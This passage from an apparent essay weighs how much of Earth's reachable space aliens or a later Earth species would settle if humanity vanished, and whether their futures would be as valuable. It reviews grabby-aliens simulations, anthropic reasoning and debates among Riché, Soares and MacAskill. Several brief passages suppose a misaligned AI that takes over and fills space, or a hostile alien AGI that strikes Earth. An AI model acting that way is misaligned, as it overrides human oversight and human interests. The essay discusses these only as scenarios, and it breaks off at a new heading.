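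The two middle columns, which are easy to confuse, show what Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* calls "space we could get to before aliens" and "space that only we could get to". (ECL is a proposal for cooperating with agents too distant to contact.) The space Earth could reach first is the space its descendants would end up with, provided a civilization can always hold what it has. The space only Earth could reach is the space that would stay empty without them. The recovered share is 1 minus the ratio of the space only Earth could reach to the space it could reach first.

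### A first estimate

Finnveden estimates that about a third of the space we could reach first is out of reach for every other civilization. The estimate comes from a simulation Finnveden published in 2019, which starts with a guess about f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization able to spread between galaxies. For the origin of life, Finnveden uses the same spread as Sandberg and colleagues, 50 orders of magnitude, but centres it on a much lower rate, so life initially looks very rare.

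Two adjustments then narrow the range of plausible values for f. The first reduces the weight on high values, because no other civilization has reached the Milky Way. If N planets could have produced a civilization in time to get here, the chance that none did is about e^(−fN), which drops towards zero once f is much larger than 1/N. The second favors higher values by weighting each value of f by the number of copies of our own civilization that would exist if it were correct, since a universe where life starts easily contains more of them. Together, they leave a fairly narrow range in which civilizations are about as common as they can be without making our empty surroundings surprising.

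For each value in that range, the simulation follows a region of about 400 billion galaxies from the Big Bang until the universe is 60 billion years old. Civilizations appear at random places and spread at 80% of light speed. Those that start earlier can reach much more space, because space is expanding. A civilization that set out 5 billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times the volume that Earth can reach now, while one that sets out 10 billion years from now will reach only 15% of that volume.

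On average, Earth's descendants get about 5% of the reachable universe. If Earth never expanded, others would eventually take 64% of that share and the other 36% would stay empty. Earth's expansion therefore raises the share of the reachable universe that is ever used by less than 2 percentage points.

The 5% is an average, pulled up by a minority of sparser worlds where Earth's descendants get much more. At the median value of f, they get only 0.5%, and others would take almost all of that share in their absence.

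### A more detailed model

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) expands the model from three adjustable numbers to eight and gives a range of plausible values for each before looking at the evidence. Four describe how hard it is for life to reach our level: the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the time easier steps take, and the chance of passing any hurdle that a planet gets only one try at. Two describe how long planets stay habitable and how suitable the early universe was for life. The last two are the fraction of civilizations that become grabby and the speed at which they expand.

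We appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years into a habitable life of 5.5 billion, and we see no grabby civilizations. The conclusions one draws from this evidence depend almost entirely on how one reasons from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1%. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with civilizations at our stage as the reference class, it is between 64% and 92%, depending on one's prior for how rare life is. Hanson and colleagues concluded the opposite, though Cook thinks they were implicitly using the same assumption. Much of the disagreement is again about whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. Anyone certain that they can should expect grabby neighbours under SSA too.

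Cook prefers a third approach, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and considers which world one should bet on being in. If exact copies of you exist elsewhere in a very large universe, they will all decide as you do, so your decision counts for more in worlds that contain more copies, and in worlds where each copy's descendants get more space. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, should then act as though the chance of being alone were about 0.2%. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest average welfare, should act as though it were between 70% and 94%, because Earth can shift the average most when there is hardly anyone else.

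Two of the example worlds show that it can make sense to act as if one world is real even when another fits our observations better. Observations like ours are most likely in a world with about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, or roughly 300 in a volume the size of the reachable one. Earth's descendants would get around 0.1% of the region open to them. The world that a total utilitarian should care about most has only 150, or about seven in each reachable volume, and Earth's descendants would get 49% of the most they could have had.

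### Weighting an empty, a sparse and a crowded world

A made-up example shows where this difference comes from. Suppose there are only three ways the universe could be:

| | Empty | Sparse | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before counting copies | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Exact copies of us (relative number) | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of reachable space Earth gets first | 100% | 30% | 1% |
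| Share of that space others would recover | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Weight ignoring copies (probability × space) | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Weight counting copies (probability × copies × space) | 0.8 | 30 | 3 |

The crowded world would have far more than three times as many civilizations as the sparse one. But most of them would see other civilizations in the sky, or would never have arisen because another one had already taken their planet, so they can't be copies of us.

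Someone who ignores copies gives the empty world 96% of the total weight. The weighted average of the three recovered shares is then (0.03 × 60% + 0.001 × 100%) / 0.831, or about 2%. Someone who counts copies gives the sparse world 89% of the weight, which raises the average to about 62%. Both calculations assume the same probabilities, space and aliens.

The crowded world has the most copies but gets only 9% of the weight, because Earth's descendants would have so little space at stake there. If we leave out the amount of space at stake and weight each world only by probability and copies, the crowded world gets most of the weight and the average recovered share rises to 90%. That average would be right for a follower of SIA estimating what fraction of Earth's territory others would recover, but wrong for deciding how much is at stake, since it treats losing 1% of the reachable universe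 as equal to losing 30%.

### From two models to 64% and 84%

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) used both models to test the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, we should assume when making decisions that other civilizations would end up with most of the resources ours could have had. The paper's conservative estimate of the share others would recover is 64%, which is the 2019 result. Its best guess is 84%, based on a graph in Cook's report that shows how much of Earth's potential territory would otherwise stay empty. Riché measured the areas on the graph and found that an average of 16% would stay empty. Both estimates count exact copies and weight each world by the space Earth's descendants would get. With SIA and no weighting by space, the second model gives about 90%.

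The hypothesis mostly fails for a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who doesn't count copies. Riché estimates that the recovered share is then at most 1% on the starting assumptions of the 2019 simulation, and at most 50% on Cook's. The reason, as in the table above, is that before counting copies, both sets of assumptions give a lot of probability to a universe with nobody else in reach, and Earth has the most to gain in those worlds. The limit is much lower for the 2019 simulation because its starting assumptions make the origin of life much less likely.

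It is a little misleading to blame CDT for this, though. A follower of CDT who accepts SIA already believes that worlds with more copies are more probable, and gets the same weights by that route. The recovered share is low only for someone who rejects both SIA and the idea that copies' decisions count. (Someone who accepted both and applied them together would count every copy twice, which is a known kind of mistake to watch for here and would make the crowded worlds look too important.)

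### How sturdy are the estimates?

The 64% and 84% figures estimate what others would take if expansion is possible, so neither is a forecast. SIA strongly favours worlds where civilizations like ours are common and almost none ever expand, because such worlds contain huge numbers of observers who see an empty sky. In those worlds Earth's descendants would probably not expand either. Both models largely exclude this possibility by setting a minimum share of civilizations that expand, one in 10,000 (Finnveden) or one in 100 (Cook). This is sensible for decisions about distant galaxies, because those decisions matter only if someone can get there.

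Both models assume that every civilization expands at the same speed and keeps what it reaches first, and both get most of their information from the same observation, that we see no other civilizations. They therefore do not independently confirm each other. The speed itself matters little, because faster civilizations would cover more space but must also be rarer for us to have seen none, and these effects nearly cancel.

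The timing of planets and civilizations matters more. The recovered share falls to 49% in a version of the 2019 simulation where habitable planets form early and civilizations arise on them quickly. In that version, most civilizations that will ever exist have already had their chance to reach Earth, and we know that none did. If planets and civilizations come late, many more have yet to arise, and the share rises to 81%. Finnveden's own range, which allows for surprises of this kind, is about 30% to 95%, much wider than the gap between 64% and 84%.

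#### Are there copies to count?

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché's introduction to the series, uses "exact copies" to mean people whose every particle is in the same position as yours. Relying on them is much safer than relying on aliens who might reason somewhat as we do, because an exact copy in the same situation cannot choose differently, except by pure chance. This is the same case as the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, and a defender of CDT will give the same reply.

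It is less clear that such copies exist, because they require a universe that is infinite, or finite but extremely large. Cook cites an estimate by Tegmark that puts your nearest copy around 10^(10²⁹) metres away. If the universe is infinite, there are infinitely many copies whether life is common or rare, so it makes no sense to say that one hypothesis has more. Both models avoid this problem by counting copies inside a huge but finite volume, which is a reasonable workaround, but nobody has a theory that justifies it.

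Counting copies also raises the recovered share only for people who think value adds up, so that a thousand copies making a good choice is a thousand times as good as one. Cook's average utilitarian counts the same copies and still ends up betting on an empty universe. (Trade with other civilizations could reverse that, if the gains were large enough.)

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests that, for people undecided between CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT), even some credence in EDT may be enough to take the hypothesis seriously, because there are so many copies that the stakes are far higher under EDT than under CDT. This argument is uncomfortably strong, since it implies that even someone 99% sure of CDT should act as if it were false. It also isn't obvious that stakes can be compared across two theories of rational choice.

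#### Wider uncertainty

Our uncertainty about the origin of life hardly lowers a result like 84% if we count copies. Once there is less than about one civilization per reachable universe, Earth's descendants get nearly everything, so making civilizations ten times rarer leaves their space about the same but cuts the number of copies to a tenth. If we give every power of ten in the density of civilizations the same probability, successive powers of ten below that point therefore carry weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. These add up to only about 1.11, even if the range extends another thirty orders of magnitude down.

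The estimate would fall if there were good reason to be confident that civilizations are far rarer than one per reachable universe, such as a proof that life needs an extremely unlikely chemical accident. For anyone who ignores copies, extending the range of uncertainty to even rarer civilizations also lowers the recovered share, because each additional power of ten of rarity then counts in full.

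#### Resources that don't last

Other civilizations might reach Earth's abandoned territory long after Earth's descendants would have. Riché guesses that the delay would range from zero at the border to 40 billion years or more. A star like the Sun burns for only about 10 billion years, so much of its fuel could be gone before a late civilization arrives. But many of those stars will have died before Earth's own probes could reach them, and small stars last far longer. A civilization might also draw mainly on gas that never formed stars, or perhaps even on dark matter, which hardly decays.

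Riché gives a 30% chance that decay matters much, with about a fifth of the resources lost if it does. The expected loss is therefore 6%, which lowers the best guess from 84% to 79%. If decay were certain to matter, with the same loss of a fifth, the two estimates would drop to about 67% and 51%. All of these numbers are rough guesses, but only a much larger loss would make the recovered share negligible.

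### Intelligence could evolve again on Earth

Everything so far assumes that if humanity disappears, the next civilization has to come from somewhere other than Earth. But Earth will probably stay habitable for another billion years or more, and most disasters that could kill every human would leave other animals alive. A species that evolved intelligence later might settle much of the space that humanity's descendants would have settled.

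Finnveden thinks intelligence is fairly likely to evolve again on Earth, because it has increased quickly in recent evolution compared with the time Earth has left. Suppose there is a one in three chance that it doesn't, and that, as in the earlier estimate, aliens could never reach about a third of the space Earth could reach first. The expected share of that space that nobody ever settles is then 1/3 × 1/3, or about 10%. Counting a later species from Earth among the other civilizations therefore raises the recovered share from about two thirds to about 90%.

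The same calculation works for other values:

| Share that aliens would recover | No new civilization from Earth | 10% chance of one | 40% chance | 67% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 67% |
| 64% | 64% | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| 84% | 84% | 86% | 90% | 95% |

The effect is largest in the top row, where there are no aliens. Someone who ignores copies, and so expects an almost empty universe, could still expect a recovered share of 40% or more. For followers of CDT, the chance that intelligence evolves again therefore matters more than anything about grabby civilizations.

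Opinions about that chance vary widely. In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), a question on a public forecasting site, 93 forecasters put it at 40%. Big Think quotes Ord as calling it "a much smaller chance than people imagine", and contrasts this with the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris's view that evolution tends towards human-level intelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks one could reasonably put both the chance of another intelligent civilization evolving and the chance of aliens settling the same star systems at 90%. Only 1% of the space would then be left empty. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.

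The main disagreement is over whether the last stretch, from animals to a technological species, was a hard step. If complex cells and animals survived, evolution wouldn't have to repeat the earlier steps. But if the last step takes 100 billion years on average, the chance of it happening again in the billion years or so that remain is about 1%. The rapid growth of our ancestors' brains is only weak evidence that the step was easy, because any species that wonders about the question must have ancestors that completed it. The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* argues that the step wasn't hard, for much the same reasons that Mills and colleagues give against hard steps. On that view, the oxygen and the animals are already in place, so another technological species could evolve quickly.

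How humanity dies also affects how likely another civilization is to evolve on Earth, and how soon. A disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours only millions of years ago. An impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs would kill nearly all large land animals, so much more would have to evolve again. A delay of a billion years would also put about a fifth of today's reachable galaxies out of range. Neighbouring civilizations might have settled some of the remaining galaxies by then, but those still count as recovered.

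Multiplying one third by one third also treats the two chances as independent, which they probably aren't. In an extreme case, intelligence is, with equal probability, either easy everywhere, so that others recover all the space, or so hard that nobody ever replaces us. Multiplying the two chances of failure would then suggest that a quarter of the space stays empty, when the expected share is half. The real link is weaker, because the rarest event may be the origin of life, which has already happened here. Still, 10% is probably too low for anyone who accepts the other two numbers.

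A new species on Earth would be a backup only if humans went extinct without a successor. Under permanent restraint, humans would still occupy Earth and would presumably stop any other animal from building what they had refused to build, so the recovered share would be whatever aliens took. A misaligned AI that settled space could keep out both aliens and a new species from Earth.

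## Would a future run by aliens be as good as one begun on Earth?

The recovered share measures only resources, and its importance depends on what other civilizations would do with them. Let a be the value aliens would get from a given amount of matter and energy, as a fraction of what Earth's descendants would get from it. If aliens recover a share r of Earth's space, humanity's disappearance loses 1 − ra of the value at stake. With r at 84%, the loss is about 19% if a is 0.97, 58% if a is 0.5, and over 99% if a is 0.01. Among people who have thought about this, some defend values of a near the top of this range and others defend values near the bottom.

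### The case for similarity

Riché thinks a is close to 1. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, introduced in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, holds that humanity's descendants would produce about as much expected value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations. Riché's guess, which he calls speculative, is that the others would produce 95 to 99% as much. (When he combines this with the recovered share, he uses a more cautious 90%.)

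The argument starts from the mediocrity principle. If we know nothing that sets Earth's civilization apart from others, we should expect it to do about as well as they do. Riché thinks the few things we do know about humans hardly help us predict how Earth will compare, because nobody can say how the traits of a founding species affect what its descendants do billions of years later.

Some invented numbers show what this requires. Suppose humans are one standard deviation more compassionate than the average species that reaches space, and the value of a species' distant future has a standard deviation equal to its average. If the correlation between compassion and that value is only 0.03, we should expect Earth's future to be 3% better than the average one, so a would be about 0.97. If the correlation is 0.5, we should expect Earth's future to be 50% better, and a would be about 0.67.

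Riché also argues that the founders of spacefaring civilizations are probably more alike than we tend to imagine. The relevant founders are the small group that shapes the first superintelligence, which on Earth might be anywhere from ten to ten thousand people. They are the winners of a long series of competitions. Life based on carbon and water probably appears sooner and more often than any rival chemistry, so it takes most of the space. It needs a planet of roughly Earth's size, because a much smaller one cools too quickly to keep its plates moving and a much larger one may end up under a thick atmosphere of hydrogen and helium. One species then comes to dominate the planet, and some of its regions, states and companies pull ahead of the rest. Evolution may also produce similar motives in many places, since helping relatives, returning favours and protecting a reputation are advantageous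 in most social species. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance*, a question on an online forum, makes a simpler version of the argument, which is that humans value fun and learning because these helped their ancestors survive, and they may have helped aliens too.

These races mostly select for ability, though. A species has to cooperate and do science to build a superintelligence, but those abilities don't determine what it wants the superintelligence for. Humans share a biochemistry, a planet and most of their evolutionary history, yet they disagree about what a good future would be.

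The argument that we know too little to compare the two futures is harder to dismiss. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate whether it would be good for a civilization like today's to spread through space with its farmed and wild animals. Their model gives a positive answer if each animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative one if it is weighted by the square root of that number. If we can't agree on whether our own future would be good or bad, a confident comparison with an alien one seems overambitious.

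But our ignorance makes the two futures equal in expectation only if it is symmetric, and it may not be. Humans will at least try to build what humans would value on reflection, while aliens will try to build what they would value themselves. Both may usually fail. Suppose nearly all value lies in a few very good futures, and Earth has a 2% chance of reaching one while a typical alien civilization has a 1% chance. Then a would be only 0.5, even though we would be deeply uncertain about how either would turn out.

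### Average value and marginal value

Riché raised the hypothesis in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written online discussion held on 17 March 2025. Tyler John, an AI researcher with a doctorate in philosophy who advises philanthropists, found it implausible. He argued that he has at least some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do, and that this control could be worth a lot because the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis is about expected value, not marginal value.

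Suppose every civilization, including ours, has an even chance of a future worth 100 or one worth nothing, for an average of 50. If humanity dies out and other civilizations take over all the space it would have settled, the expected loss is zero, because their futures are also worth 50 on average. Now suppose a project raises Earth's chance of the good future from 50% to 51%. The project's marginal value is 1, which nobody on Earth could have added to an alien civilization's future.

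So John's claim about control and Riché's claim about averages can both be true. Together, they favour work that improves Earth's future over work that only ensures Earth has one, which is roughly what Riché already recommends.

People on Earth can raise the average value of their future if they have enough control over it. If they are going to raise their chance of the good future to 80%, Earth's average is 80, and extinction would mean a loss of 30. But aliens can steer their futures too, and their average already includes the results of those efforts. Earth's future would be better than average only if we did more to improve it than is typical for a civilization at our stage, and we have no other civilization to compare ourselves with.

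MacAskill, who was also on the panel, made a related point. If Earth's future has value V, and people could raise it to V+ or lower it to V− if they all worked on it, then assigning V to the aliens' future rather than V+ or V− seems arbitrary. MacAskill would instead ask how Earth's prospects compare with those of a civilization drawn at random, and thinks we could reasonably conclude that Earth's are quite a bit better or worse.

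Riché answered that the problem is small as long as V, V+ and V− differ by less than about 1%, but conceded that they might differ by more once people can predict the effects of their actions much better, for example if they choose the values of the first superintelligence. This is a large concession, because most people who work on alignment think that what the builders of superintelligence do will make an enormous difference to the future, and on that view a spread of 1% is far too small. Anyone who accepts Riché's reason for thinking the three are similar, that the founders' traits predict almost nothing, should also doubt how much anybody can do to improve the far future.

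John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much the same as letting another civilization take over. Riché thinks it would be much worse. The hypothesis compares civilizations that might still succeed or fail at alignment, whereas a misaligned AI comes from a civilization that has already failed.

### Soares's ranking

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, thinks a is tiny. In 2022 he sorted possible futures into seven classes, according to what happens in the space that Earth's descendants could reach first:

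| Outcome | What it means |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value comes about |
| Weak Utopia | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the space with splendid civilizations of ordinary humans |
| Pretty Good | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience |
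| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares then asked how likely each class is under different rulers. If humans build a superintelligence and solve the whole problem of aiming it at what they would ideally want, the result is close to the best possible almost by definition. If the ruler is a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem, he mostly expects outcomes from Pretty Good down to Unconscious Meh, and thinks even Weak Dystopias would be fairly rare. If the ruler is a misaligned AI built by humans, he expects Unconscious Meh, a universe full of some pointless molecular pattern. He puts the probability of a Strong Dystopia below 0.5% in every case. All his probabilities are off-the-cuff, and he says they would probably change if he thought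 about them longer.

He judges futures by what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown wiser together, a standard known as coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks a future shaped by a random alien species' ideals would be much better than an empty universe. But he also suspects it would be orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never built superintelligence and whom nobody disturbed. A future with aligned superintelligence would be far better still. If a is below 0.01, as this suggests, the share that aliens recover hardly matters because it is worth so little.

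Soares argues that he isn't simply favouring his own species, because caring about strange minds is itself a human value, which aliens may or may not share. He imagines ant-like aliens about to wipe out a weaker species in their own territory. Humans would want to protect the weaker species, and could want this without expecting thanks. Because this value has so many separate parts, a species that evolved elsewhere would probably lack most of them.

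Soares expects aliens' values to be closer to ours than a misaligned AI's would be. Evolution favours creatures that survive and multiply, often in groups, which probably gives them at least some concerns we would recognize. Training rewards an AI for doing well at whatever tasks its developers choose, so its goals are less likely to overlap with human values. The overlap could also make an alien future worse, because a species that cares about the same things we do is more likely to do something terrible with them. Soares thinks that both the best and the worst alien futures would come from conscious aliens, but he guesses that the overlap helps on balance.

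Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument about humanity's descendants gives some support to the view that a future run by aliens would be better than an empty one. They expect future agents to value either what we value or things we are neutral about, and think it very unlikely that anyone would value exactly what we find bad. The same seems true of aliens. However, the argument doesn't cover harm done through indifference. People developed factory farming to get cheap meat, not to make animals suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude only that colonization by aliens may be worse than colonization by humanity's descendants.

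#### Aliens may be better at alignment

Soares and Riché partly answer different questions. Soares compares aliens who have succeeded at alignment with humans who have also succeeded, while Riché compares averages that include the failures. Soares guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI, but is much more pessimistic about humanity. Other species may be smarter or better coordinated, and a hive mind might have no need to race to build AI.

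This can reverse the comparison. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of succeeding, two thirds of alien species succeed, and a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing. If success for humans is worth 100, Earth's future is worth 10 on average. A random alien civilization's future is worth more than that if an aligned alien future is worth more than 15. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment on Earth could therefore think that a is above 1 even if they think human ideals are six times as good as alien ones. Soares can't, because he thinks the gap in ideals is much wider.

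### Would aliens feel anything?

Much of Soares's low opinion of alien futures comes from doubt that aliens are conscious. He puts the probability that many advanced species are sentient at about 25 to 33% (odds of 1:2 to 1:3). This estimate assumes that his picture of consciousness isn't hugely mistaken, and he thinks there is about a one in four chance that it is.

It may sound odd that something could build starships without feeling anything. Soares imagines a time machine that performs random actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and resets time if it hasn't. Anyone living through the final attempt would see a chain of events that led with uncanny precision to paperclips, defended against every obstacle, though the machine never plans or learns anything. So steering the world doesn't strictly require a mind that feels. (A machine that gets unlimited retries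 is a long way from anything evolution could produce, so this establishes only that the two can come apart in principle.)

He suspects that human consciousness came from a contingent shortcut in our evolution, and he distrusts inferring consciousness from behaviour. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently saying "I sneezed" to oneself after a sneeze. Seeing a dog sneeze would give us no evidence that it had silently said this, because we can explain the sneeze without assuming that it did.

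Another participant in the March 2025 symposium gave a reason to expect consciousness to be common. Octopuses seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a worm with a very simple nervous system. Either consciousness evolved at least twice, or about a thousand connected nerve cells are enough to produce it. This would be good evidence if we knew that octopuses are conscious, but the main reason to think so is that they act intelligently, and Soares rejects this kind of inference.

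The disagreement also affects how much worse a misaligned AI would be than aliens. Soares is 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. MacAskill thinks that if AI takes over, there is at least an 80% chance that there will be many conscious AIs. If MacAskill is right, consciousness is a much weaker reason to prefer aliens to the AI that might replace us.

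An alien future might have value even if the aliens feel nothing. Soares thinks the most common kind of alien is probably unconscious but still something humans would come to see as kin, with a history, a culture and interesting things to say. He finds it plausible that, on reflection, people would strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain would consider the two universes equally good.

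### Does expansion select for certain values?

The aliens who would settle space in Earth's place are the ones who spread, so they may not be typical of alien species. Jim Buhler argues that expansion selects for some values over others. A species that is content at home, or worries that settling space will spread suffering, leaves the galaxies to species that want as much as they can get.

This selection effect can be strong. The volume a civilization settles grows with the cube of its expansion speed, so if one civilization in ten expands at 90% of light speed, the rest expand at 30%, and none blocks another, the fast tenth ends up with 75% of the settled space. If civilizations that are more eager to expand also tend to care less about suffering, then the aliens who hold the most space are worse than the average alien.

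But a civilization with nearly any goal can want to expand. One that wants to prevent suffering has a reason to reach distant galaxies before a careless civilization does, and a kind civilization can launch the same probes as a ruthless one and put off enjoying its resources until the race is over. So the selection may depend less on what civilizations ultimately want than on what they refuse to do while expanding.

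*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) summarizes "Can goodness compete?", a talk by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith distinguished two ways that goodness could be a disadvantage in competition. An aligned AI may be slower or more expensive to develop and run, and good values may themselves be a handicap, for instance if they include rules against certain acts. Competition can also leave every party worse off.

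In space, the speed of light probably keeps these disadvantages small. A scruple that slowed a civilization's expansion by 1% would reduce the volume it reached by only about 3%. In an economy, growth compounds, so a disadvantage of 1% a year would leave a group with about a third of its rival's wealth after just over a century. Selection for ruthlessness should therefore be much stronger before a civilization leaves its home planet than after. This should be true of Earth too. If only the most acquisitive groups on any planet get to shape its superintelligence, then Earth's founders will resemble those elsewhere, as Riché says, but their shared acquisitiveness is not reassuring.

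In the extreme case, space fills with pure resource-maximizers, which want matter and energy only to get more of them. Carlsmith has asked whether such a universe would be as bleak as it sounds. It might contain a great deal of science and engineering, and perhaps cooperation on a huge scale, since all of these help with getting resources. Some people would value these things whatever their purpose. If the work required conscious minds, they might enjoy it, but they might equally suffer, because a maximizer would choose whichever kind of mind worked best. It would also have no use for its resources once there were none left to take. On Soares's scale, this future could be anything from Pretty Good to Weak Dystopia, and it is hard to narrow the range because we don't know what kind of mind works best.

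### How the answer depends on what makes a future good

Moral realism is the view that some moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. If every sufficiently advanced civilization discovers these facts and acts on them, aliens and humans will end up pursuing the same things, and a is close to 1. Discovering the facts would not be enough, since a civilization could know what is good and not care. Soares denies that any set of values exists independently of what anyone thinks, and adds that even if one did, humans would have no reason to adopt it merely because it existed.

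If intelligence leads aliens to the moral truth, it should presumably lead a misaligned superintelligence there too, and then it would hardly matter who controlled the galaxies. Supporters of convergence may not want to accept this. To trust aliens but not the AI, they would have to think that evolved or social creatures have some trait that makes them care about the moral truths they discover.

If a good future is instead whatever humans would want after ideal reflection, the answer depends on how demanding those wants are. On some views, value rises in proportion to resources, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to use them come close to the best. MacAskill, in *Better Futures* (2025), calls views this hard to satisfy "fussy". On a fussy view, aliens with slightly different aims would achieve almost none of the possible value. The same would be true of most humans if reflection left people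 with even modestly different ideals. In that case, someone who regards alien rule as almost worthless should think much the same about rule by their neighbours.

Less demanding views treat aliens better. In the symposium, MacAskill described a paradise that never leaves the solar system, where a very large population lives extremely well for five billion years. There are about 10²² stars in reach, so if value were proportional to resources, this paradise would achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He finds that hard to believe, and it suggests that value has an upper limit which a single solar system could get more than halfway to. Aliens would then find it much easier to do nearly as well as humans. There would also be little left to lose in the distant galaxies, whoever took them. (If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, one flourishing alien civilization anywhere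 might already have used up most of it, and whether humanity survives would barely matter. MacAskill says he is not happy with any of these views.)

#### Suffering-focused views

Some people hold that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. One reason is a conclusion that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius drew from the rival view that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. On that view, a world where everyone flourishes would be worse than one with a larger number of people in torment, provided the second world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living.

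On a suffering-focused view, few futures are better than an empty universe, and a universe run by Soares's unconscious aliens is nearly as good as an empty one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that someone with a strong view of this kind may not want humans to settle space, even if the future has a far better balance of good and bad than the present. But Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, has asked what follows if human colonization would be more humane than alien colonization. If aliens would otherwise settle the same space and treat its inhabitants worse, even someone who cares only about suffering has a reason to want humans to get there first.

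*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists considerations on both sides, without endorsing them. Humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, so they may also be more compassionate than other species that reach space. But humans are sentient and care about sentience, so their descendants are more likely to fill space with minds that can suffer. In a conflict, an enemy might also hurt such minds deliberately, because humans would make concessions to stop it. The first consideration compares humans only with animals from one planet, few of which could ever have built a civilization. The second assumes that the aliens are not sentient, so for someone who accepts it, whether aliens are sentient may matter more than how compassionate they are.

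#### Aliens as the ones who benefit

Aliens could benefit from resources as well as look after them. Michael St Jules, another of the symposium's guests, thinks we should make people happy but have no reason to create happy people. On that view, it is no loss if humanity's descendants never exist. MacAskill pointed out that almost anything we do changes which people are later born on Earth, so it is hard to benefit particular future humans. But our actions today don't change which aliens will exist far away, so we could make those aliens better off by leaving them our resources.

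## What could happen when Earth's descendants meet another civilization?

Contact could come early, if a signal, a probe or an alien AI reaches Earth in the next few centuries, or late, when expanding civilizations meet in deep space. Under the grabby aliens model, early contact is very unlikely. In the two simulated cases described earlier, 1% of civilizations meet another within 19 million years (at half the speed of light) or 6 million years (at three quarters). If we spread that 1% evenly over those years, the chance of a meeting in the next thousand years is about one in two million in the slower case and one in 600,000 in the faster one. In both cases, most meetings come hundreds of millions of years from now or later.

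A message is more likely than a visit, because light travels faster than any frontier can expand. If a civilization expands at 90% of light speed, its frontier has yet to arrive in 27% of the space its light has reached, and anyone there could hear from it first. At 99% of light speed, the share is 3%. A civilization that wanted attention could easily get it. Astronomers find quasars across the universe in ordinary sky surveys, and a typical quasar is only about a hundred times as bright as a galaxy. Nobody has found a beacon like that, so any large civilization in range is probably not trying hard to reach everyone.

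### Naudé's case for an alien threat

Naudé expects any advanced civilization we meet to be an AGI, since many could have started hundreds of millions of years before us, and argues that such an AGI would threaten our existence. Part of the argument rests on the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. Under this hypothesis, civilizations hide because any of them might be attacked if discovered. One civilization might attack another because it can't be sure of the other's intentions, and because a weak civilization might suddenly become strong.

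Naudé models contact as a game in which Earth either broadcasts or keeps silent, and an alien civilization that hears a broadcast can reply, ignore it or strike. A strike destroys Earth and gives the attacker a small gain, because Earth can no longer become a danger. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. In this model, the aliens therefore strike if they hear a broadcast, so Earth should keep silent.

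The result is built into the game's payoffs, which give a friendly reply no value, so Earth has no reason to broadcast even if strikes are rare. The game also leaves out the risk that a strike reveals the attacker to someone who can destroy it, though Naudé mentions that an attacker would worry about this. If removing a future rival were worth 1 to the attacker and its own destruction were worth −1,000, it should hold back when that risk is more than one in 1,000. A cautious attacker would also have little reason to wait for radio signals, because Earth's oxygen has been a detectable sign of life for hundreds of millions of years.

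Naudé also argues that civilizations have strong reasons to expand. Resources on any one planet run out, natural selection may favour expanders, and even a peaceful civilization might settle its neighbourhood to keep a hostile one out. This argument is more convincing because it requires only a few civilizations to expand, but it predicts late contact.

That matters for Naudé's advice to speed up AI. If neighbours will stop Earth's expansion in every direction after 500 million years, starting a year later moves the border inward by about half the distance a probe covers in a year, and Earth loses about one part in 300 million of its territory. This is about 15 times the loss from the same delay in an empty universe, but a ten-year delay is still worthwhile if it raises the chance of aligned expansion by even one part in 30 million. Unless early contact is much more likely than in the models,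 the alien threat is a poor reason to speed up AI.

Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may project human habits onto machines. An AI that never had to compete for food might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them, or it might study the galaxy from home with instruments we can't imagine.

### Could a message do harm?

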